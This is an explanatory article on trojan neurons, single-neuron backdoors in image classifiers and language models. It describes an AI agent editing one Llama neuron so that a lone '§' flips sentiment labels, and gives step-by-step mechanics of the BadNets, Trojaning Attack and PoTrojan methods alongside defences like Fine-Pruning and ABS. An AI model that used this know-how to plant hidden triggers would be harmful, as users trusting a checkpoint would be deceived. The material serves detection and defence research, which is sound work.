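# Trojan neurons: single-neuron backdoors in pretrained language models and how they are found

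## What a trojan neuron is

A trojan neuron is a unit inside a neural network whose activation or suppression is enough to change the network's output drastically. Attackers plant some trojan neurons so that a chosen word or phrase makes the model misbehave, while others arise unintentionally in ordinary training. The idea comes from work on image classifiers in the 2010s. By 2026 researchers had applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and installed hidden behaviours by rewriting one to seven neurons.

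A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Developers save these numbers in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who downloads and runs a checkpoint is trusting whoever last modified it.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a written description of a hidden behaviour and had it edit the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 1.24 billion parameters. The model's task was to label reviews. Each prompt showed two labelled examples and a new review, then ended with "Sentiment:". The model's answer was either "Positive" or "Negative", whichever it gave the higher probability. In one run the agent edited only one neuron, Neuron 0 in the last layer, changing 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the total.

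The edited model labelled ordinary reviews as accurately as before. But when a lone section sign, §, followed "Sentiment:", it labelled 2,037 of 2,041 positive film reviews from IMDb as Negative. It did the same to all 2,045 positive reviews from Yelp, a source the agent had not used while editing. Similar strings, such as a double §§ or a § in the middle of the review, raised the error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. Every other number in the checkpoint stayed the same, so the new behaviour can only come from Neuron 0. In the experiment's other 17 runs, the agent spread its changes over millions of weights.

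### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, or trojan, if it appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. The trigger here is the lone §, but it can also be a word, a phrase or a small patch in an image. The payload is the output that the backdoor produces, which here is the false label "Negative".

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example with a longer trigger. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, however, the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. When a user suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but if the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:" it answers Quito. The model's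 ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

Researchers describe a backdoor with two main numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably it works:

ASR = triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload ÷ all triggered inputs in the test

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy, since an owner would notice if the model performed worse. Khilar's working backdoors have an ASR near 1.00, and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88.

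ASR should be measured only on inputs for which the payload would be a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues compute it on positive reviews only. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) likewise excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. ASR should also be compared with how often the untouched model makes the same mistake. Before the edit, the model wrongly labeled about 0.7% of positive reviews containing a lone § as Negative. The definition of success also varies. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run commands on a computer, and counts a success only when the complete payload, several tokens long, appears. A 99% ASR for a one-word label is therefore not comparable to a 99% ASR for a whole command. Zeng and colleagues also report leakage, the share of runs without the trigger in which the payload appears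 anyway.

Clean accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. After Liu and colleagues' agent edited the Llama models, they mislabelled 0.73 percentage points more of the positive reviews and 0.55 points fewer of the negative ones, measured on ordinary reviews from the source that the agent had not used. Accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions per test set flipped. Counting errors separately for each class would reveal the shift.

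### How a transformer produces the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. Khilar's model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers usually describe their internals using the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Llama-3.2-1B). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. It then passes through a series of blocks (16 in this model), each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each layer reads from the residual stream, which means it takes the current vector as input, and writes to the stream by adding the result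 of its computation to that vector. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and a backdoor with a precise trigger depends on this. The strings "§" and "§ §" end in the same token, so the final token's vector is the same for both at the start of the network. Only attention can add the information that another § came before it. By the last block, the final token's vector reflects the whole context, which makes the real trigger much easier to distinguish from similar strings.

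Feed-forward layers work on each token's stream separately. After the last block, the model rescales the final vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each token an output score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. So if a layer adds a vector that points in the same direction as the stored vector for "Negative", the score for "Negative" goes up.

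### Inside a feed-forward neuron

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 of these neurons in each layer. Like many recent models, it uses a gated design called SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced. In the notation of gate, up and down weights, the output of the whole layer is a sum over its neurons:

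MLP(h) = Σₙ silu(gateₙ · h) × (upₙ · h) × downₙ

Here h is the residual stream after a rescaling step, and gateₙ, upₙ and downₙ are neuron n's three vectors. The dots stand for dot products, so gateₙ · h and upₙ · h are single numbers. The activation is silu(gateₙ · h) multiplied by upₙ · h. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

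The gate and up weights determine when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the down vector determines what it writes. Suppose that upₙ · h is 3. If gateₙ · h is 6, the activation is about 18. If gateₙ · h is −6, the activation is about −0.04, which is some 400 times smaller in magnitude, so the neuron has almost no effect. To make the neuron fire only on a trigger, an attacker needs a gate vector whose dot product with h is positive when the trigger is present and clearly negative otherwise.

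The formula also accounts for the size of Liu and colleagues' edit. Three vectors with 2,048 entries each make 6,144 numbers, which is one complete neuron. The new gate stays almost shut on ordinary reviews and near-miss strings, and opens on the lone §. The new down vector follows the difference between the stored vectors for "Negative" and "Positive". Leaving aside the final rescaling, the neuron's effect on the answer is

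change in (Negative score − Positive score) = activation × down · (stored vector for Negative − stored vector for Positive)

When the activation is large enough, this term outweighs everything the rest of the network has computed about the review. Neuron 0 is in the last block, so no later layer can counteract it.

A neuron's down vector alone does not reveal which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When the gate is open but upₙ · h is below zero, the neuron subtracts its down vector instead of adding it. Reversing the signs of both the up and the down vector does not change what the neuron does.

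The simplest test of what a neuron contributes is ablation, setting its activation to zero and seeing what changes. A neuron is dormant if ablating it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Dormant neurons are attractive to an attacker because overwriting a neuron destroys whatever it did before. Lazarus, the attack Zeng and colleagues describe, rewrites dormant neurons.

### Three meanings of "neuron"

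The literature on trojans uses the word "neuron" for at least three different objects, and a result about one may not hold for another. In recent work on language models, the word most often refers to the MLP neuron described in the last few paragraphs.

Some papers, such as *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2023), instead use "neuron" to mean a residual coordinate, which is one entry of the residual stream. Ablating a coordinate is a much broader intervention than ablating an MLP neuron, because it removes everything that the original token vector and all the layers up to that point have added to that entry. Ablating an MLP neuron removes one contribution from one layer. An MLP neuron also doesn't correspond to a single coordinate, since its down vector generally has nonzero values in every coordinate.

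An all-important coordinate is also surprising in theory. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, even though "coordinate 2100" would now refer to something else. The basic architecture therefore gives little reason for one coordinate to matter far more than the rest. Where one does, training is the more likely explanation.

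Zhang and colleagues use the word "neuron" in yet another sense. In their "neuron-level" attack, the neurons are the units of the model's output vector, the final representation that a user feeds into their own classifier. The attacker trains the model so that a trigger forces this entire vector to preset values, whatever the rest of the input contains. Any classifier the user later adds then tends to give every triggered input the same label. The name is a little misleading because the attack fixes all the output units together and does not depend on any single one. The attack is part of the subject's history, but it is not evidence that one neuron can carry a backdoor.

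### Planted and natural trojan neurons

A planted trojan neuron is one that an attacker inserted, rewrote or retrained, such as neuron 0 in the edited Llama model. The attacker chose its trigger and payload.

A natural trojan neuron arises in ordinary training, without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues called coordinate 2100 of Llama-2-13B a "natural Trojan" because suppressing it can reduce the model's output to gibberish. Such a unit has no designed trigger, so an attacker has to search for an input that pushes it to a damaging value. The harm also tends to be cruder, because breaking a model is easier than making it give one particular wrong answer.

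Defenders can detect a rewritten neuron by comparing a suspect checkpoint with the official release, provided they have a trustworthy copy of the release. This comparison cannot reveal a natural trojan neuron, because the official release contains it too.

Backdoors in general, whether or not they end up in a few neurons, enter a model by three routes:

- **Training data.** An attacker can tamper with the examples that a model learns from, as in Khilar's experiment or in Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from pre-training in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French, the subject of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).
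- **Program code.** An attacker can corrupt the software that trains the model, a method that Zhang and colleagues list among earlier attacks.
- **Weights.** An attacker with write access to a finished checkpoint can change its numbers directly, as Liu and colleagues' agent did, which, unlike poisoning the data, allows a free choice of which neurons will carry the backdoor.

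## The first neural trojans: poisoned data, retrained neurons, inserted neurons (2013–2018)

Geigel (2013) described an early neural trojan in *Neural Network Trojan*. He trained a network on a tampered dataset, altered the software around it, and encoded malware in the weights alongside the information the network needed for its ordinary task. When a specific input arrived, the altered software interpreted the network's output as program code. This trojan attacked the computer, whereas later designs make the network give a wrong answer.

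Geigel (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, calls the difficulty an "embedding problem", in which one network has to memorise the payload while generalising from the ordinary data. Errors in the payload matter more because a program with a few wrong bytes will usually crash, while a classifier that gets a few examples wrong can still be useful. The attacker therefore needs a great deal of control, and Geigel assumes that they develop the software, run the training and testing, choose how to encode the data, and can repair any errors left in the network's output.

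An attacker in that position could hide malware in the software without a neural network, so the network mainly serves as a hiding place. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out that the attack is also limited to networks that are part of a program. The checkpoint alone would do nothing unusual, and no neuron in it acts as a switch. The designs of 2017 and 2018 removed the dependence on a surrounding program by making the network itself give the wrong answer.

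### Stamped and relabelled images

By 2017, training an image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network someone else had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest trainer could do. In their main scenario, the user sends the trainer a training set and the network's architecture, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user then tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and rejects it if its accuracy is too low.

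The user has fixed the architecture and would notice extra parts, so the trainer can't add a second network to look for the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when the trigger is there. One set of weights has to both classify normal images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues do this by poisoning the training set. They copy a random share of the training images, stamp the trigger on each copy, change its label to the one they want, and add the copies to the training set. Then they train the network in the usual way. Only the stamp distinguishes a copy from its original, so the network has to rely on it to fit the false labels.

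Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image, so the trigger could not appear by accident. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, the team trained a network to read the first digit as the second when the trigger was present. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and every network gave the false label on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. In another version, the team trained the network to read every digit with the trigger as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of those images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. The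 attack still succeeded when poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training set.

The second test used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

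| Trigger | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

A user who checked only the averages would probably accept all three networks. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (last column) fell by 12 points, which a class-by-class test would have shown. Gu and colleagues report one network per trigger, so some of that drop may be chance variation between training runs.

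They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but not how often it does.

In *BadNets*, the attacker controls the whole training run, but other work soon showed that much less can be enough. In a late 2017 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues reproduce in their survey, 57 poisoned photographs of faces with purple sunglasses overlaid gave a success rate above 90% against a face recognition network. The trigger was an ordinary accessory, so anyone who knew about it could wear a pair. *Neural Trojans* (2017), which appeared two months after *BadNets*, is motivated by the same concern that buyers of trained networks cannot check the integrity of their suppliers.

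### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues examined their poisoned networks to see which neurons carried the backdoor. These were convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their early layers, possibly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But in the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active when the yellow square was present and inactive otherwise. The average activations of the other neurons hardly changed.

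Training had produced something close to trojan neurons without anyone choosing them. An average activation map shows only a correlation, though, and the team did not ablate the three groups. Better evidence came from a test of transfer learning, in which a user takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another. In this test, the user downloads the backdoored US network to classify five types of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which contain the neurons that respond to the trigger, and trains the later layers from scratch.

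This retraining gave the network new classes, so the yellow square no longer triggered a fixed false label, but it still reduced accuracy. The network correctly classified 61.6% of Swedish signs with the square, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from a US model without the backdoor. On clean signs, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate, at 74.9% against 72.7%.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the three groups of neurons in the US network by a constant k before the user retrained it. Poisoning alone had lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with the honest network. With k = 20, accuracy on stamped signs fell to 45.1%, and with k = 100, it fell to 30.8%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches the network with k = 20.

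Amplifying the three groups hurt performance on stamped images much more than on clean ones, which supports the idea that these neurons carry the trigger signal. However, clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3% at k = 20 and 59.4% at k = 100. If the neurons had been completely inactive on clean signs, multiplying their inputs should not have changed clean accuracy.

### Choosing a neuron and computing its trigger

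An attacker who downloads a published model usually has no access to its training data, and so cannot follow the *BadNets* recipe. Liu, Ma and colleagues addressed this case in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), first released as a technical report in 2017. The group was mostly at Purdue University and is separate from the team that edited Llama. Their main target was VGG-Face, a public face recognition network with 38 layers. They wanted the network to identify a person as the actor A.J. Buckley whenever the photograph carried a small stamp.

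The group tried the obvious approach of continuing to train the model on other people's faces with the stamp added. This worked on those faces but on only 36% of stamped images from the original dataset. They attribute the low rate to the small weight changes such training makes, which are too weak to override an answer the network already gives with confidence.

They therefore turned the order round. Rather than picking a trigger and making the network learn it, they picked a neuron and computed a trigger that would excite it. The attack has four steps:

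1. **Choose a neuron.** The attacker scores the neurons in one of the middle layers and takes the highest.
2. **Compute the trigger.** The attacker fixes a region of the image, such as a square or the outline of a logo, and adjusts the pixels inside it by gradient descent, a method that makes many small changes, each in the direction that reduces an error. The error here is the squared difference between the neuron's activation and a high target value.
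3. **Make substitute training data.** For every person the network knows, the attacker starts from an average face and adjusts it until the network assigns it to that person with high confidence. The results rarely look like the person, but they serve the same purpose in training.
4. **Retrain the later layers.** Each substitute image appears twice, once plain with its correct label and once stamped with Buckley's label. Training strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to Buckley's output and lowers other weights that lead there, so that ordinary faces still get the right name.

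The score in the first step is the sum of the absolute weights coming into the neuron from the layer before:

score(t) = Σⱼ |wⱼₜ|

where wⱼₜ is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to candidate neuron t. A neuron with incoming weights 2, −3 and 1 scores 6, and one with weights 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The group adopted the rule because some neurons hardly responded however long they adjusted the pixels, and these turned out to have weak connections to their neighbours.

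This is an early case of an attacker using an importance score, although "importance" is a loose description. The sum ranks neurons by how strongly the previous layer can affect them. It doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output, which the attacker can create afterwards by retraining.

Liu, Ma and colleagues compared neuron 81, which their rule had selected in one layer, with a neuron picked at random. The computed trigger raised neuron 81's value from 0 to 107.06, while the same procedure left the random neuron at 0. They then completed the attack with each neuron.

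| | Neuron 81 | Random neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with its computed trigger | 107.06 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy after the attack | 71.7% | 57.3% |
| ASR on faces from the original dataset | 91.6% | 47.4% |
| ASR on faces from another dataset | 100% | 99.7% |

A single pair of neurons is weak evidence for a selection rule, especially when one of the two did not respond at all. In the last row, which covers the faces of strangers, the attack succeeded almost every time with either neuron. The network's predictions for people it has never seen have low confidence, so a small influence is probably enough to change them. The choice of neuron mattered when the attack had to overturn a confident and correct prediction.

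Other comparisons help explain why the group worked with one inner neuron. When they computed a trigger to excite Buckley's output directly, the ASR on the original dataset was 18.7%, against 100% with an inner neuron. When they chose an arbitrary trigger, looked for neurons that responded to it, and increased the weights from those neurons to the output, they reached only 65% clean accuracy and 64% on stamped images. An arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly but none strongly. On faces, using more neurons at once lowered the ASR, from 86.8% with one neuron to 81.3% with two and 53.4% with all neurons in the layer. In a smaller speech recognition network, the ASR was 100% in all three cases, so the advantage of a single neuron depends on the model.

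The attack worked on all five networks the group tried. One classified the attitude of sentences, and the trigger was a five-word sequence in a 64-word input. There, the attack had an ASR of 90.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Another network steered a car in a simulator and drove it off the track when a certain billboard stood by the road. On face images, success depended heavily on how visible the stamp was. In one series of tests, an opaque stamp worked on 98.8% of images from the original dataset, while a stamp with 70% transparency worked on 36.2%.

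The face attack took more than three and a half days on a laptop, according to the group's table of timings, and nearly all of that time went into making the substitute images. In their text, however, they report less than a day for any model.

The backdoor partly survived transfer learning, as in *BadNets*. After the group retrained the last two layers of a trojaned age classifier to classify gender, the model's accuracy was 76.2% on clean images and 56.0% on stamped ones. A clean model retrained the same way scored 76.7% and 74.8%.

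As a possible defence, Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest examining which wrong answers a model gives. The original face network's mistakes were spread almost evenly across all the people it was trained to recognise, while the trojaned network's mistakes fell disproportionately on the target.

### Adding a neuron to a finished model

Retraining takes time and changes many weights. *PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by adding a new neuron to a trained network and leaving every existing weight unchanged. The new neuron takes its input from one layer and sends its output to the next. As long as it outputs zero, the network behaves exactly as before.

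A toy version shows what such a neuron has to do. Suppose that the previous layer has four neurons, and that the trigger produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 1) there. The attacker gives the new neuron the incoming weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5. Its output is the weighted sum minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative:

output = max(0, w · a − 2.5)

For the trigger, the weighted sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 0.5. The attacker connects the neuron to the target class's score with a weight of 20, which raises that score by 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the scores were 8 for the correct class and 1 for the target class, the target class now scores 11 and the network predicts it.

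| Activations in the previous layer | Weighted sum | Neuron's output | Added to the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1), the trigger | 3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), a clean input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), one entry away from the trigger | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are 1 where the trigger has a 1, and −1 where it has a 0. Every entry that differs from the trigger lowers the sum by 1, so only the trigger, out of 16 possible patterns, gets above 2.5. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would make the neuron also fire on the four patterns that differ from the trigger in one entry. Any attacker who builds a neuron this way has to choose between a trigger that works under slightly varying conditions and a low risk of accidental firing.

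Zou and colleagues chose the strictest option. Their neuron fires only when the weighted sum exactly equals a set value:

output = 1 if Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ = θ, and 0 otherwise

To find θ, the attacker runs the chosen trigger image through the network and records the sum. The paper's demonstration uses a small network that converts four-digit binary numbers to decimal. The added neuron has four incoming weights of 1 and fires when the sum is 4, which happens only for 1111. Its outgoing weight of −1 then lowers the network's output from 14.922 to 13.922, which rounds to 14 instead of 15. The other 15 inputs give the same answers as before.

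An exact sum doesn't always distinguish the trigger from clean patterns, because different patterns can add up to the same number. With incoming weights of 1, the trigger (1, 0, 1, 1) and the clean pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) both have a sum of 3, so the neuron would fire on both. Such coincidences are much rarer in a real network, where the activations are decimal numbers. The image networks in the experiments also have arrays of values where the toy example has single numbers, and the added neuron's thresholds are arrays too.

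The equality rule requires an activation function that ordinary networks do not have. A second version does nearly the same thing with three neurons that use on/off activation functions. The first neuron fires when the sum is at least θ. The second has the same weights with reversed signs and fires when the sum is at most θ + σ, where σ is a very small number. The third fires only if both of the others do, so the sum must be between θ and θ + σ.

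The attacker can set the outgoing weights using any picture of the target class. The weights are the difference between the inputs that this picture produces in the next layer and those that the trigger image produces. When the neuron fires, it adds this difference, so the later layers receive the same numbers as they would for the target-class picture. The network's confidence in the false label then equals its confidence for that picture, which ranged from 0.20 to more than 0.99. An attacker without such a picture can compute suitable inputs by gradient descent, which gave confidence above 0.91 in all ten tests.

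Zou and colleagues tested the design on AlexNet and VGG16, image classifiers with 8 and 16 layers. They picked five trigger images and inserted both versions at every layer of both networks, for a total of 240 trojans. Each trojan fired on its own trigger image, and none fired on any of 1,000 other photographs. For a given trojan, that result is compatible with a true rate of accidental firing of up to about 0.3% per image (at 95% confidence). The result applies only to photographs similar to those in the test.

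A PoTrojan neuron is triggered by one particular image, whereas the stamp in *BadNets* can go on any stop sign. The neuron does not fire even on near copies of its trigger, so brightening or recompressing the file would probably stop it. Zou and colleagues name this as the method's main shortcoming. Their perfect triggering rate therefore does not show that the attack is stronger than one that fools a network on 90% of stamped stop signs.

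An added neuron also changes the size of a layer, so anyone who has the checkpoint and knows the published architecture could detect it by counting neurons. Zou and colleagues assume that many customers cannot look inside the model because they receive it as compiled code or as a chip. The one-neuron edit to Llama leaves the layer size unchanged because it overwrites an existing neuron.

### Poisoned data and edited weights compared

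The documentation of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting trojans, also distinguishes attacks that poison data from attacks that alter weights directly, and the two kinds leave different evidence.

| | Data-poisoning backdoor | Weight-level backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The training data, or the whole training run | Write access to a finished model, usually without its training data |
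| What the attacker controls | The trigger and the false label, but not which neurons learn them | The trigger, the output and the neurons that carry the backdoor |
| Number of weights changed | Potentially every weight that training updates | From no existing weights (an added neuron) to all the weights in several layers |
| Where the evidence remains | In the poisoned examples, if anyone has kept them, and in the trained weights | In the differences between the altered model and the original |
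| Which defences apply | Inspecting the training data; retraining on clean data; searching the model for triggers or for neurons that respond only to them | Checking signatures; comparing the weights with the original; searching the model for triggers or unusual neurons |

Signatures and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) can show that someone has replaced or altered a model after its release. They don't protect against a dishonest trainer, whose official release already contains the backdoor, and they protect only people who check them. Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages with no hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained networks. One popular model did not match its listed hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The mismatch was probably due to a harmless update, but a malicious replacement would also have caused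 one.

Inspecting the training data can reveal stamped and mislabelled images, but it can't show whether someone edited the checkpoint later.

Several of the attacks do not fit neatly into one column. *Trojaning Attack* starts from a finished model and a chosen neuron, as a weight-level attack does, but then trains on stamped and relabelled images, as *BadNets* does. The images are synthetic and never leave the attacker's computer, so inspecting the original training data would reveal nothing. Comparing the model with the original checkpoint would reveal changes throughout the retrained layers but none in the chosen neuron's incoming weights, because retraining begins in the layer after it. The neuron therefore responds to images as it did before the attack, but its effect on later layers has changed.

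Most of the results in *BadNets* come from poisoned data, but its strongest transfer-learning attack also multiplies the weights of selected neurons, and its threat model explicitly allows the trainer to set parameters by hand. Jin and colleagues nevertheless class *BadNets* as a data-driven trojan, and put *Trojaning Attack* in a separate category of model-based trojans that exploit the network's internal structure.

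PoTrojan is the clearest weight-level design of the three because it needs no poisoned examples and does not retrain the network. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) also avoided retraining. From 2021, other researchers built backdoors by setting a network's existing weights by hand.

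## Searching image classifiers for compromised neurons (2018–2022)

In the backdoored traffic-sign network from *BadNets*, three groups of neurons were active only when the yellow square was present. If most backdoors depend on compromised neurons like these, a defender can disable a backdoor by finding and removing them. Gu and colleagues found these neurons by comparing images with and without the square. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison and needs another way to find them.

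Between 2018 and 2022, researchers searched image classifiers for several signs of a compromised neuron. Such a neuron may be inactive on clean images. Raising its activation may push the output towards one label. Small changes to its weights may cause many errors, or the weights themselves may look abnormal. An attacker who hides one of these signs does not necessarily hide the others.

Most of this work concerned convolutional networks, where researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron. A channel is the output of one filter at every position in the image, so pruning a neuron means removing a filter.

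### Neurons that are silent on clean images

A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, reasoned that the backdoor probably occupies neurons that ordinary images don't use. Their defender has the suspect network and a set of clean validation images, and gives each neuron a simple score:

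score(n) = average activation of neuron n on the clean images

The defender then removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, lowest score first, and measures accuracy after each removal. At first, neither accuracy nor the ASR changes, because the first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The ASR then collapses as the defender removes neurons that respond only to the trigger. Eventually the defender removes neurons needed to classify clean images, and accuracy falls. The defender cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, so the fall in accuracy is the only signal to stop.

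The team rebuilt three published attacks to test this. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one target person. A speech recognition network classified each spoken digit as the next one up when a noise pattern was present. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack. Pruning until accuracy had dropped by 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

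The ASR dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. This shows that the backdoor depended on some of the less active neurons, but not that it depended on only a few of them.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons will remove these and leave the backdoor in place, because it shares its neurons with the ordinary task.

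Pruning alone failed against this pruning-aware attack. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. On the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. Thus, only some training procedures leave backdoor neurons inactive on clean images, and a backdoor can work without that inactivity. A neuron that activates moderately on clean images can still signal the trigger by activating much more strongly.

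The team responded by fine-tuning the network after pruning, training it a little more on clean data. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable against an ordinary backdoor because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates the neuron. Neurons that are inactive on clean images therefore keep their weights, but pruning can remove them. The pruning-aware attack moves the backdoor into active neurons, where fine-tuning can overwrite it.

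| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it on the traffic-sign task. Fine-tuning took minutes on the team's hardware, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

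The combined defence still relies on the assumption that more training on clean data leads the network away from the backdoor, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg acknowledged they could not guarantee. An attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and might find weights close to a solution that keeps the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to retraining from scratch, but did not determine how much a defender would need.

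### Neurons that push the output towards one label

Fine-Pruning does not determine whether a model has a backdoor or which neurons carry it. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) addressed both questions by changing one neuron's activation at a time and watching the output. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the practice of applying electric current to brain cells to learn what they do. Five of the paper's six authors had worked on *Trojaning Attack*.

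The search needs the network and one clean image per class:

1. **Record.** The defender runs an image through the network and notes every neuron's activation.
2. **Sweep.** The defender picks a neuron, holds the rest of its layer fixed, and varies its activation over a wide range while recording the output score of every label.
3. **Compare.** The defender repeats the sweep on images from other classes and looks for neurons that raise the same label every time.
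4. **Confirm.** For the ten best candidates, the defender tries to reconstruct a trigger.

One image per class is enough because a trigger has to work on any image. In a clean network, the internal activations that produce the label "airplane" occupy limited regions. In a network with a backdoor to "airplane", another such region cuts across the whole activation space. Liu, Lee and colleagues compare this region to a ridge. Sweeping the compromised neuron's activation should cross the ridge from any starting point.

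The score has two parts. For neuron n and label t, it uses the rise in t's output score on the least favourable image, and then compares the two labels that rise most:

lift(n, t) = minimum over images of (highest score of t during the sweep − score of t before it)

score(n) = largest lift − second-largest lift

Suppose a neuron raises the output for "airplane" by 9 and the output for the next most affected label by 1. Its score is the difference, 8. Another neuron raises "airplane" by 9 and "ship" by 8, so its score is 1. The second neuron probably responds to a feature that airplane and ship pictures share. Taking the minimum score over images excludes neurons that have a large effect on some pictures but not on others.

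In principle, the defender could calculate the curve exactly, because with the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output follows straight segments as one activation varies. But the number of segments can multiply with each layer, and an exact scan of a large network took hours. ABS therefore samples the curve and takes extra points where it bends.

A benign neuron can also score high, because the sweep may use activations that no image can produce. In one digit network, a benign and a compromised neuron had similar curves. No image, clean or triggered, raised the benign neuron's activation above 1.8, but a triggered image raised the compromised neuron's to 10.4.

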